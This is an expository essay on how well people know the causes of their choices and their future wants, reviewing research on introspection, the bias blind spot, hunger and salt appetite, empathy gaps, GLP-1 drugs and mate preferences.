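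Suppose that looking at a pair last made it seem sheerer. A shopper who said "this one is sheerer" would then have correctly reported the impression that motivated her choice. She would not have known that the pair's position had caused it, and she couldn't have found that out by examining her thoughts, however carefully. But if she had no such impression until the interviewer asked for a reason, she was wrong about her motive as well. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

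The women who read about the job applicant faced a related difficulty. A reader might have known that the spilled coffee annoyed her, but to report how it affected her rating, she had to estimate how much she would have liked the same applicant without the spill, and she never read that version of the file.

Critics can also object that the researchers picked causes people were unlikely to notice. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were bad at finding them. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Even so, a pair's place in a row and a word learned earlier in the session are unusual things to base a choice on. Studies of such influences can show that people sometimes misreport the causes of their choices, but not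 how often. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when a cause is both conspicuous and plausible, as when a man dislikes a stranger who has just hit him.

Agreement between participants and observers is weaker evidence than it first appears. A driver who sees the light turn green and a passenger who guesses this from the traffic will give the same reason for setting off, although only the driver saw the light. In the job-applicant study, the observers' guesses about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the real effects, so the readers had almost no room to do better. It is harder to explain why the readers shared the observers' mistakes on the other ratings, because insight into their own judgments should have helped them avoid these. But each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so one odd result can change it a great deal. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that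 the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

Wilson later conceded that he and Nisbett had overstated their case in 1977, though he kept the central idea. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that people fail to know themselves mainly because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, and less often because they push away unwelcome thoughts.

### Comparing what people say with how they choose

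Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a fairer test: measure how much weight a person gives to each feature of her options, ask her to report those weights, and see whether she reports them more accurately than someone without access to her thoughts. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this with 723 people in the United States in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two options described by nine features in a table. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants each had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it afterwards.

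The method is easiest to follow with a renter who considers only size and kitchen quality. Each home has a score from 0 to 1 on both features:

- Home A: size 0.8, kitchen 0.3
- Home B: size 0.4, kitchen 0.9
- Home C: size 0.6, kitchen 0.1

She chooses A over B, and later B over C. The model assumes that a home's value to her is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature:

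*V* = (*weight of size* × *size*) + (*weight of kitchen* × *kitchen*)

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model only makes her more likely to choose the home with the higher value. The probability that she picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−*t*(*V*A − *V*B)))

where *t* measures how consistently she picks the better home. If *t* is 10, two possible sets of weights give these probabilities for what she did:

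| Her choice | If size has weight 0.75 and kitchen 0.25 | If size has weight 0.25 and kitchen 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 82% | 3% |
| B over C | 62% | more than 99% |
| Both choices | 51% | 3% |

With the first set of weights, A is worth 0.675 to her and B 0.525, so she would probably choose A. With the second set, A is worth 0.425 and B 0.775, so she would be very unlikely to choose A. Her two choices together are about 17 times as probable with the first set as with the second, so the first set fits her better. A computer makes the same kind of comparison for all 100 choices to search for the weights that fit best.

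The researchers then compare the fitted weights with the ones she reports. If she reports a weight of 0.8 for size and 0.3 for the kitchen, she is wrong by 0.05 on each. If she reports 0.3 and 0.8 instead, her average error is 0.5. With nine features, the researchers can also calculate the correlation between each person's stated and fitted weights.

Some people base their choice of home on a single feature. Some treat every feature they care about as equally important, and some notice only which home is better on a feature, not by how much. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted six methods of choosing, which included weighing every feature fully and various combinations of these shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed everything fully. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked accurate reports as wrong.

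Participants' stated weights were close to the fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. Around half the people choosing homes used only one feature and could get a perfect score by naming it, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at identifying their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

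Morris and colleagues next recruited observers, who each reviewed all of one participant's choices and then estimated that person's weights. The observers earned more money for greater accuracy. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, while the people who had made the choices scored 0.80 and 0.57 without being paid for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The participants met this standard, even though these observers had seen every choice and so were better informed than those Nisbett and Wilson had used.

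The result would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between stated and fitted weights. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three of them expected a figure as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. (Researchers have since given language models the same kind of test.)

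### Why both results can be true

The renters' success does not overturn the stocking experiment, because the two studies tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues listed every feature in a table, so participants didn't have to discover what might affect them. They also randomised which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time, so a mild preference for the right-hand option would have had little effect on the fitted weights. Participants reported only on the listed features and their method of choosing. A renter could therefore know exactly how much she cares about kitchens without knowing that she favours whichever home she looks at last.

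Some participants probably knew their weights because they had deliberately adopted a rule. Someone who decides early on to always take the larger home only has to remember that decision. Nisbett and Wilson could accept this, because they agreed that people know their own intentions.

Doing better than an observer doesn't prove that people observe their own choices directly. A renter may remember from past experience that she hates small rooms, which an observer doesn't know. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. The result is also compatible with Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, because the renter has evidence that the observer lacks, such as what she silently says to herself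 about the kitchen.

The fitted weights are estimates from a model that assumes, among other things, that a person kept the same weights through all 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think errors in the model would mostly make people look less accurate than they are. They are more worried about whether the findings apply outside the laboratory, where people choosing a home seldom see its features scored in a table and an influence may be harder to notice. They also warn that people might not want to know, or to admit, what sways their choices about other people. In speed dating, people's stated preferences for a partner have sometimes predicted their choices poorly, and people underrate how much their neighbours influence them.

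### Confidence in one's own explanations

In the study of homes and films, participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. People's confidence in their self-knowledge therefore needs an explanation other than accuracy.

The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied this confidence by asking people about bias. In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people considered themselves less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. The researchers called this tendency the bias blind spot. In another study in the paper, participants thought a peer was biased when he explained his test result in a self-serving way, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving explanations. Other participants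 insisted that their flattering ratings of themselves were objective even after reading how bias could have affected them.

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) use a questionnaire about 14 biases to measure people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. People rate from 1 to 7 how strongly each bias affects them and how strongly it affects the average American. Someone who gives the average American a 5 and herself a 3 scores 2 on that item, and her blind spot is her average score over all 14. A high score doesn't prove she is mistaken, since some people really are less biased than others. But in one sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85 per cent thought they were less biased than average, and only one person thought they were more biased. At most half of a population can be less biased than its typical member, so many of them must have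 been wrong.

Wanting to look good explains part of this. Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* adds that people look for bias in their own thoughts when they judge themselves, but in behaviour when they judge others. A manager who keeps hiring graduates of his old university might search his memory for any wish to favour them, find only thoughts about their ability, and decide he has been fair. A colleague would look at the people he hired. Because bias tends to work unconsciously, the manager would find nothing even if he were heavily biased, but he treats finding nothing as evidence of fairness. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion.

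*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, supports this account. Participants relied more on thoughts than on behaviour when they assessed their own bias, but not when they assessed other people's. Pronin and Kugler also recorded people saying whatever came into their heads as they considered whether bias had affected an earlier answer. The speakers persuaded themselves that it probably hadn't, but observers who heard the recordings weren't convinced.

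People rarely discover in everyday life that such confidence is misplaced. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. If he sleeps well during the most stressful week of his life, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him. People were similarly overconfident in the photograph experiment, where 84 per cent said afterwards that they would notice if someone switched the pictures in front of them.

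These findings about confidence do not show how often people are wrong. The renters were mostly right about how much weight they gave each factor, but they might have been just as certain if they had been wrong, so a person's certainty about why she did something is a poor reason to believe her, though she may well be right.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge the experiments reach

Most of these experiments test whether people know what led them to act. Accuracy depends on the kind of influence, so the experiments give no single rate. People can often report how much they cared about a feature they were deliberately considering, but they often miss an influence they would never think of as a reason.

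The experiments also offer some evidence about whether people know what they want now. The renters' stated weights partly described their preferences, and their choices mostly matched those weights. But the people in the photograph experiment readily praised faces they had rejected seconds earlier, perhaps because their preferences were weak. Asking people for reasons may even make them worse at reporting what they like. Wilson and colleagues had some people write down why they liked or disliked a set of puzzles before rating them. The ratings of people who did this were worse predictors of how long they then played with each puzzle than the ratings of people who did not.

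There is much less evidence here about whether people can foresee what they would do in other conditions. Nisbett and Wilson describe one relevant case, from Latané and Darley's research on emergencies. People who heard about the experiments predicted that other witnesses would not affect whether they helped, but the participants had helped less when others were present. This prediction was about the effect of other people's presence, not of a change in one's own bodily state. No one in any of these studies had to explain why a drive exists.

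The renters described their choices soon after making them, when they were presumably no hungrier or more frightened than before. Their accuracy is therefore no evidence that well-fed people can predict what they will choose when hungry.

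## Hunger and the craving for salt

Hunger and the appetite for salt are useful drives to start with because researchers can create the bodily need, measure it and remove it. They can also watch the same food become pleasant or unpleasant as the need changes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more enjoyable to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one, and that an animal short of salt can enjoy the taste of seawater.

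### Reward as relief from a need

The body works properly only when its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt stay within narrow limits. Physiologists call keeping them there homeostasis, and the ideal level of each a set point. Theories of learning usually assume that animals seek rewards, without explaining what makes something rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that an outcome is rewarding if it moves the body closer to its set points.

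They use "drive" for the size of an animal's need at a given moment, rather than for the evolved mechanism behind it. It is a function of the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Each *h* is the present level of something the body regulates, and each *s* is its set point. The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from the set points. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

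reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose the only thing that matters is energy, with a set point of 100. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is (100 − *h*)². A meal that supplies 10 units of energy then has a very different value to the same animal at different times:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
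| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

At 95, the meal has no value because it leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below it before eating. At 100, the meal is unpleasant. The animal has learned nothing new about the food, so a change in its body alone can turn a reward into a punishment.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward will also keep its body as stable as it can, provided that it values rewards less the longer it has to wait for them. Without that preference for earlier rewards, an animal at 60 would have no reason to eat straight away rather than starve until it reaches 20 and then eat its way up to 100. Starving would raise its drive from 1,600 to 6,400, a punishment of 4,800, and eating would then lower it to zero, a reward of 6,400. The total is 1,600, the same as the animal would gain by eating straight away.

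In the model, hunger can also weaken wants unrelated to food. Suppose an animal is 20 units short of water and finds a drink that supplies 10. If it has eaten well, the drink reduces its drive from 400 to 100 and is worth 300. If it is also 40 units short of energy, the drink reduces its total drive only from about 1,649 to 1,603 and is worth about 46. Keramati and Gutkin mention evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in the same way. But they chose values of *n* and *m* that would make needs compete because animals were already known to behave like this, so the model describes the competition precisely but doesn't explain why it exists.

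An animal can't wait until it has digested a meal to find out how much good it did. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it directly to their stomachs, although both routes quenched their thirst equally well. It would also explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy.

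Keramati and Gutkin give especially tasty food a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 150, the meal that was worth −100 to a fully fed animal is now worth 50, so the animal keeps eating. Eating dessert after a large dinner is a familiar example. The bonus fits overeating into the model but doesn't explain where the extra pleasure comes from.

### A craving without any lessons

In 1940, Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter of Johns Hopkins University described a boy of three and a half who craved salt. As a baby he had licked it off crackers and bacon. Later he ate it straight from the shaker, and "salt" was one of the first words he learned. When he went into hospital because of unusually early sexual development, the staff gave him an ordinary diet, and he died about a week later. The autopsy showed that disease had damaged his adrenal glands, which make the hormones that help the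 body retain salt, so he had needed the extra salt to stay alive.

The boy knew he wanted salt but could not have known why he needed it. However, he had been eating large amounts of it for more than two years, so he might have learned that it made him feel better. Most of what Wilkins and Richter knew about his eating habits came from his parents' memories.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, ruled out this kind of learning in an experiment on 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing. After at least 50 rounds of training, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite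 wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of salt deficiency, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time they saw it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the sugar lever and still ignored the third. When their salt levels returned to normal, much of the attraction disappeared, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

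This is hard to explain if wants come only from past rewards. In a standard model of learning, an animal estimates what a signal is worth and corrects the estimate after each experience by a fraction *a* of its error:

new value = old value + *a* × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a rat has learned that the lever is worth −10, and *a* is 0.2. The rat then runs short of salt, so salty water is now worth +10 to it. The first taste raises the lever's value only to −6, and the value doesn't become positive until the fourth taste. But the rats in the experiment were attracted to the lever before they had tasted any salt while short of it.

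The rats must have remembered something from their training, since they ignored the lever that had signalled nothing. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats had learned which taste the salt lever predicted, and that their brains recalculated the value of this taste according to their present need. Keramati and Gutkin's model can produce the same behaviour if the animal predicts what it will receive and then values it according to its current state. If the animal only stores the rewards it received in the past, their model fails for the same reason as the standard model.

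The rats therefore learned the connection between the lever and salt, but didn't have to learn to want salt when they lacked it. Even Turner, who doubts that genes can attach a drive to a learned concept, could accept this, because the taste of salt reaches the brain along predictable nerves. Earlier studies also suggest that the craving is unlearned. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that drank a bitter or sour liquid because it had once contained salt, though they had not yet tasted salt while deficient in it.

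Rats do worse when they have to choose an action by remembering what it used to bring them. Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again. A signal can apparently arouse a new want immediately, while decisions based on memory still reflect the old one. People may be misled in a similar way when they predict what they will want next week from what they enjoyed when their bodies were in a different state.

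The brain circuits that produce the craving are less well established than the behaviour itself. Robinson and Berridge found that when animals short of salt saw the lever, activity increased in several regions involved in reward, including the nucleus accumbens, which receives the chemical messenger dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not change animals' appetite for salt.

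### Six months of semi-starvation

Between November 1944 and December 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied how prolonged hunger affects healthy men. They wanted to know how best to feed people who had starved during the war. Their 36 volunteers were conscientious objectors. For 12 weeks the men ate about 3,200 calories a day. For the next 24 weeks they ate roughly half as much while still doing chores and walking 22 miles a week, and they lost about a quarter of their weight. The researchers then spent 12 weeks testing different ways of feeding them back to health, and observed some of them for another eight weeks.

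Hunger changed much more than how eagerly the men ate. They talked and dreamed about food, and some who had never cared about cooking began to read cookbooks. They lingered over small meals to make them last. Most lost interest in sex. Many became irritable or depressed and avoided company. A few secretly broke the diet, though they had volunteered out of conviction and knew the experiment depended on their sticking to it.

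Keramati and Gutkin's model would predict the men's loss of interest in sex, because a large need makes relief from other needs less rewarding. Their interest in cookbooks is harder to explain, since reading a recipe brings the body no closer to its set point. Recipes may attract a starving man because they signal food, just as the rats nibbled a metal lever because it had become a signal for salt, even though it couldn't supply any.

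When the men could eat freely again, many of them ate enormous meals and still felt hungry. Their preoccupation with food often took months to fade. Eating their fill evidently didn't restore their former wants, perhaps because they took so long to regain the weight.

The men knew they were hungry, but they were less reliable about other effects of starvation. They reported that their concentration and judgement had deteriorated, although tests showed no loss of mental ability. During recovery, one man cut off three of his fingers with an axe and could not say afterwards whether he had done it on purpose.

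Keys had no comparison group that lived under the same conditions but ate normally, so some of the irritability and withdrawal may have come from spending a year as an experimental subject. The obsession with food is hard to attribute to anything but hunger. The study doesn't show whether the men could have foreseen how they would change. They knew they would be hungry, but they may not have expected to lose interest in their girlfriends and start collecting recipes.

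### Choosing for a future appetite

The economist George Loewenstein argued that people find it hard to imagine what they will want in a different bodily or emotional state. He called this an empathy gap, because a person misjudges her future self much as she might misjudge somebody else. When she is full or calm (a "cold" state), she underestimates how strongly hunger or fear will affect her, and when she is hungry or afraid (a "hot" state), she finds it hard to imagine that the feeling will pass. A shopper who has missed lunch may fill her trolley with food she won't want after dinner.

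Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that they would receive a week later. Half chose just after lunch, when most were full, and half in the late afternoon, when most were hungry. Within each half, some expected their snack just after lunch and others in the late afternoon. The healthy choices were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. When the researchers returned, they told everyone they could take whatever they liked.

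The table shows how many people chose an unhealthy snack. The figures for the final choice come from the number who changed their minds.

| When choosing in advance | When receiving the snack | Unhealthy choice in advance | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People choosing a snack in advance allowed for their future appetite. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry again, but only 44 per cent did so for a time when they would be full. Their present appetite also affected their choice, although being hungry now should make no difference to what someone will enjoy next week. Hungry people were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack than those who had just eaten, by 22 percentage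 points if they would be hungry when they received it and by 18 points if they would be full.

A hungry clerk who orders chocolate for a day when he will have just had lunch may be starting from what he wants now and not adjusting enough. This is a simpler explanation than the theory that people deceive themselves to impress others, which doesn't easily account for his order because it does nothing for his reputation.

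The other pattern in the table is larger. In every group, people were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack on the day than in advance. This includes the people who were hungry both times, who could predict their future appetite simply by noticing their present one. Read and van Leeuwen therefore attribute the change to a preference for immediate pleasure. They give an example in which each snack brings some benefit when a person eats it and some later:

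- Healthy snack: 25 immediately and 200 later
- Unhealthy snack: 100 immediately and 100 later

Suppose a healthy snack brings an immediate benefit of 25 and a later benefit of 200, an unhealthy one brings 100 of each, and people count any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value. If they are about to eat, they choose the unhealthy snack, because it is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and the healthy one 25 + 100 = 125. If both snacks are a week away, all the benefits count for half, so the healthy snack is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. A person can therefore choose fruit for next week and chocolate when the day comes, without having been wrong about anything. She may know that she will want chocolate, and choose fruit in the hope of restraining herself.

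The employees' snack choices are ambiguous evidence for an empathy gap, because the employees never said what they expected to want. Someone who has just had lunch may choose an apple because he can't imagine being hungry, or because planning to eat healthily feels easy on a full stomach. The researchers also inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, so people who chose in the late afternoon may have differed in other ways, such as being more tired.

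Other studies asked people more directly what they expected to feel. In one cited by Read and van Leeuwen, people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In another, Loewenstein and colleagues let people choose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried the questions and become curious. These results suggest that the difficulty of predicting feelings is real and not limited to food, though neither study measured how well people predict hunger.

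### What happens when a drug reduces appetite

Recent obesity drugs let researchers study the opposite change. GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, helps reduce appetite. Semaglutide, sold under names such as Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, and tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and another gut hormone.

People on these drugs eat much less. *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* describes a trial in which 30 adults with obesity ate 24 per cent less when they took semaglutide. In another, 15 people with type 2 diabetes ate 38.9 per cent less than on a placebo, yet their ratings of how good the meals tasted did not change significantly. The second trial was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate change in these ratings, but it suggests that people can want less food while enjoying it almost as much as before.

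In the six-week trial reported in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, participants on tirzepatide ate 72 per cent fewer calories at lunch by the end than at the start. By the third week, they were eating less than people on a placebo, and brain regions that regulate appetite responded less to fatty and sugary foods. "Cognitive restraint", meaning deliberate efforts to limit eating, was one of the few measures that did not change, so participants apparently ate less because they wanted less food, not because they tried harder to resist it.

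Many patients say that GLP-1 drugs quieten "food noise", their name for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) reviews the research on it. In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 American adults, about half said they experienced food noise at least occasionally, and 18 per cent said often or always. Randomised trials show that the drugs reduce appetite and cravings, but the evidence that they reduce food noise itself comes mostly from studies that compared different people at one time or relied on patients' memories.

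Food noise may also be a new name for something familiar. Scores on one food noise questionnaire correlated at 0.83 with scores for preoccupation with food. Ortiz-Martínez notes that cutting calories can intensify thoughts about food, as it did in Minnesota, so some patients may have made their food noise worse by dieting. *Beyond the prescription* objects that the term treats ordinary hunger as an illness and owes much of its appeal to prejudice against fat people. This objection is a reason to be careful about calling these thoughts abnormal, but it doesn't cast doubt on patients' reports that the thoughts became less frequent.

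Interviews give some clues to what patients believed about their appetites before treatment. One patient in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* said, "I would have always described myself as a grazer". Others had known that they thought about food constantly, and were surprised when these thoughts suddenly stopped. Some seem to have regarded the thoughts as part of their character, and had not foreseen that a change in a bodily signal could stop them. A patient in *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity*, a study of people whose obesity results from damage to a brain region that controls appetite, said, "I was never full before". Someone who has never felt full might assume that other people have the same appetite and more willpower, though this patient didn't mention believing that.

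Patients who now feel little hunger may misremember how hungry they used to be, just as the students who changed their minds about busing misremembered their original opinions. Researchers could test this by asking patients before the first dose how often they think about food and what they expect to change, and comparing their answers with what happens.

The drugs seem to alter the state of a drive rather than teach people new habits. According to *Food noise as a missing piece in obesity treatment*, food noise returns within days or weeks after patients stop the drugs, and in one trial people regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year of stopping semaglutide. Weight loss can increase hunger, so part of the returning appetite may be the body's response to being lighter.

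A Danish user of an earlier GLP-1 drug, quoted in *Beyond the prescription*, recalled deciding to have a piece of chocolate, looking at it and almost vomiting. Like the pregnant woman who suddenly couldn't bear coffee, this person knew at once that the food was repulsive, but had decided to eat it because of an appetite they no longer had.

People usually know when they are hungry, which fits the theory that a strong bodily signal makes a drive easier to understand. They are much worse at predicting how hunger, or its absence, will change the other things they want. The evidence for this is strongest for choices made a few hours or days ahead. It is much weaker for lasting changes like those in the Minnesota starvation experiment, because few people report their expectations before they begin to starve.

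## Choosing a partner

Most adults can say what sort of partner they want, though few have opinions about their appetite for salt. The evolutionary function of sexual attraction is also unusually clear. A partner supplies half of a child's genes and often some of its food and protection, so ancestors drawn to healthy, helpful partners would have left more descendants.

For decades, researchers studied attraction mainly by asking people to describe their ideal partner. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (Eastwick and Finkel, 2008) traces this work to the sociologist Reuben Hill, who found in 1945 that men cared more than women about a partner's looks, and women cared more than men about financial prospects. In 1989 the psychologist David Buss reported the same two differences among 10,047 people in 37 cultures. He argued that ancestral men could judge a woman's fertility by her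 looks, and that a man's resources helped a woman's children survive.

Buss was explaining how people choose partners, but his evidence came from questionnaires. Selection could favour a taste for good providers only if that taste affected whom women had children with. If people's descriptions of their ideal partner have little to do with whom they find attractive, even consistent answers are weak evidence about the evolved drive.

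### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what someone says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. If a woman agrees to see funny men again more often than dull ones, her choices reveal a preference for humour, and the size of the difference shows how strong it is. Many studies instead use participants' ratings of how attracted they feel. These ratings still rely on self-report, but participants only have to say whether they like someone, not why.

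Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy*, distinguish two common ways to measure stated preferences: asking how important a trait is and asking how much of it the ideal partner would have. The answers are related but not interchangeable. Someone attracted to introverts can easily say that her ideal partner is quiet, but she can't sensibly say how important extraversion is to her.

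### What happened at the speed dates

At a speed-dating event, single people have a series of short conversations with strangers and then say privately whom they would like to meet again. Researchers can therefore see whom each person turned down as well as whom they chose, which they can't do by studying only couples.

Todd, Penke and colleagues (2007), in *Different cognitive processes underlie human mate choices and mate preferences*, gave 46 adults a questionnaire before a speed-dating event. People who rated themselves highly on a trait tended to want it in a partner, a pattern known as "likes attract". But these stated preferences did not predict their choices. Men chose women for their looks. Women were much more selective, and chose men whose overall desirability matched the women's ratings of their own attractiveness. The sample was small, and *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract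 in Human Mate Choice in China* points out that each couple had only five minutes to talk.

Eastwick and Finkel followed 163 American undergraduates for a month after a speed-dating event. Before the event, the students rated how much they valued looks and earning prospects in a partner, and their ratings showed the usual differences between men and women. Afterwards, they completed up to ten questionnaires about people they had met at the event and others they had become interested in elsewhere. The researchers used 17 measures of romantic interest, so their conclusions did not depend on a single yes-or-no answer.

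A partner's looks and earning prospects had the same effect on men's interest as on women's. Students' own ideals also didn't predict what attracted them at the speed-dating event. In an earlier speed-dating study that Eastwick and Finkel describe, the correlations between stated preferences and decisions ranged from 0 to 0.17.

Eastwick and Finkel suggest that the students relied on a theory about what people find attractive, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on theories about stockings. People rarely choose partners, so they have few chances to correct a mistaken theory. Eastwick and Finkel also mention the hot-cold empathy gap. For example, a woman chatting calmly with friends may sincerely want a loyal, reliable partner, and soon afterwards fall for an exciting, unpredictable man.

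### A test in 43 countries

These studies were too small to detect a weak link between what people say they want in a partner and whom they like. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) looked for one among 10,358 people in 43 countries, using 22 languages. Reviewers approved the design and analysis before data collection began, so the researchers could not choose a method to suit the results.

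Participants rated 35 traits from 1 to 11 for how desirable they would be in an ideal partner. People in relationships then rated their partner on the same traits, and single people rated the person they would most like to be with. Six more questions, such as whether they would turn to that person first with a problem, measured how strongly they felt about him or her.

Earlier researchers had disagreed partly because they scored the match between ideals and partners in different ways, so Eastwick and colleagues used all four common methods. In the table, a figure of 0.19 means that when the first quantity is one standard deviation higher, the second is 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.

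| What the researchers related | Result |
|---|---|
| How much a person wants a trait, and how much of it the partner has | 0.33 |
| How closely the partner's whole profile fits the person's ideals, and romantic feeling | 0.37 |
| The same, after subtracting the average person's ratings | 0.19 |
| How much a person wants a trait, and how much that trait affects romantic feeling | 0.04 |

The figure of 0.33 is weak evidence that ideals guide attraction, because people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have, or see in a partner whatever they hoped to find. The figure of 0.37 is misleading because nearly everyone wants a loyal, supportive partner who isn't quarrelsome. A man who sees his girlfriend that way will be happy with her, and she will fit his ideals, but she would fit a stranger's almost as well.

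Subtracting the average ratings leaves what is distinctive about each person's ideals. The match then has a much smaller effect, 0.19, which falls to 0.11 when the analysis also includes how well the partner fits the average person's ideals. That general fit has an effect about three times as large, 0.34. People's descriptions of an ideal partner therefore reflect fairly well what people in general like, but are a poor guide to how one person's tastes differ from another's. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that a match on all 35 traits explains only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in how well particular couples suit each other.

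The researchers also ranked the 35 traits by how desirable people said they were, and by how closely each one went with romantic feeling:

| Trait | Rank by what people said | Rank by what they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| Supportive | 3 | 3 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
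| Religious | 31 | 31 |

The two rankings mostly agreed, but people underrated physical traits and overrated patience and good listening. Part of the gap may come from the method. Participants supplied all the ratings themselves, and someone may think his girlfriend smells wonderful because he loves her. However, the same pattern appeared among single people rating someone they were interested in.

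When asked, men again rated looks higher than women did, and women rated earning potential higher than men did. But looks were almost equally related to romantic feeling in both sexes (0.46 for men and 0.45 for women), and so was earning potential (0.27 and 0.28). Both sexes underrated looks, women by about 13 places out of 35 and men by about six. Women overrated earning potential by about four places, and men underrated it by about four.

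Self-deception might explain why people think they value patience over sex appeal, since that makes them look less shallow. It less easily explains why women would exaggerate their interest in a man's salary, which doesn't obviously flatter them. Both mistakes would make sense if people answer partly from shared beliefs about what men and women want, and those beliefs exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

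Participants in the worldwide study reported their ideals and their feelings in one sitting. Eastwick and colleagues therefore surveyed another 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Among the 189 who found a partner between surveys, their earlier ideals still predicted how they felt about that partner, with a corrected match of 0.24. Among the 687 who were single both times, the match between their earlier ideals and the person they now wanted had an effect of only 0.01. The researchers have no firm explanation, but rejection may have changed these people's ideals, or single people may see a match only when they have just been thinking about what they want.

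### How a trait can matter while a stated preference predicts little

The low figure of 0.04 is consistent with the finding that looks, humour and loyalty all matter, because it measures only how much a trait's effect differs between people who say they want it more and people who say they want it less. On average, a partner who is one standard deviation higher on a trait inspires 0.27 standard deviations more romantic feeling. For someone who says she values the trait one standard deviation more than average, the effect is 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.31. For someone who says she values it one standard deviation less, it is 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23. The trait attracts both people by similar amounts, so their questionnaire answers are little help in predicting whom either will like.

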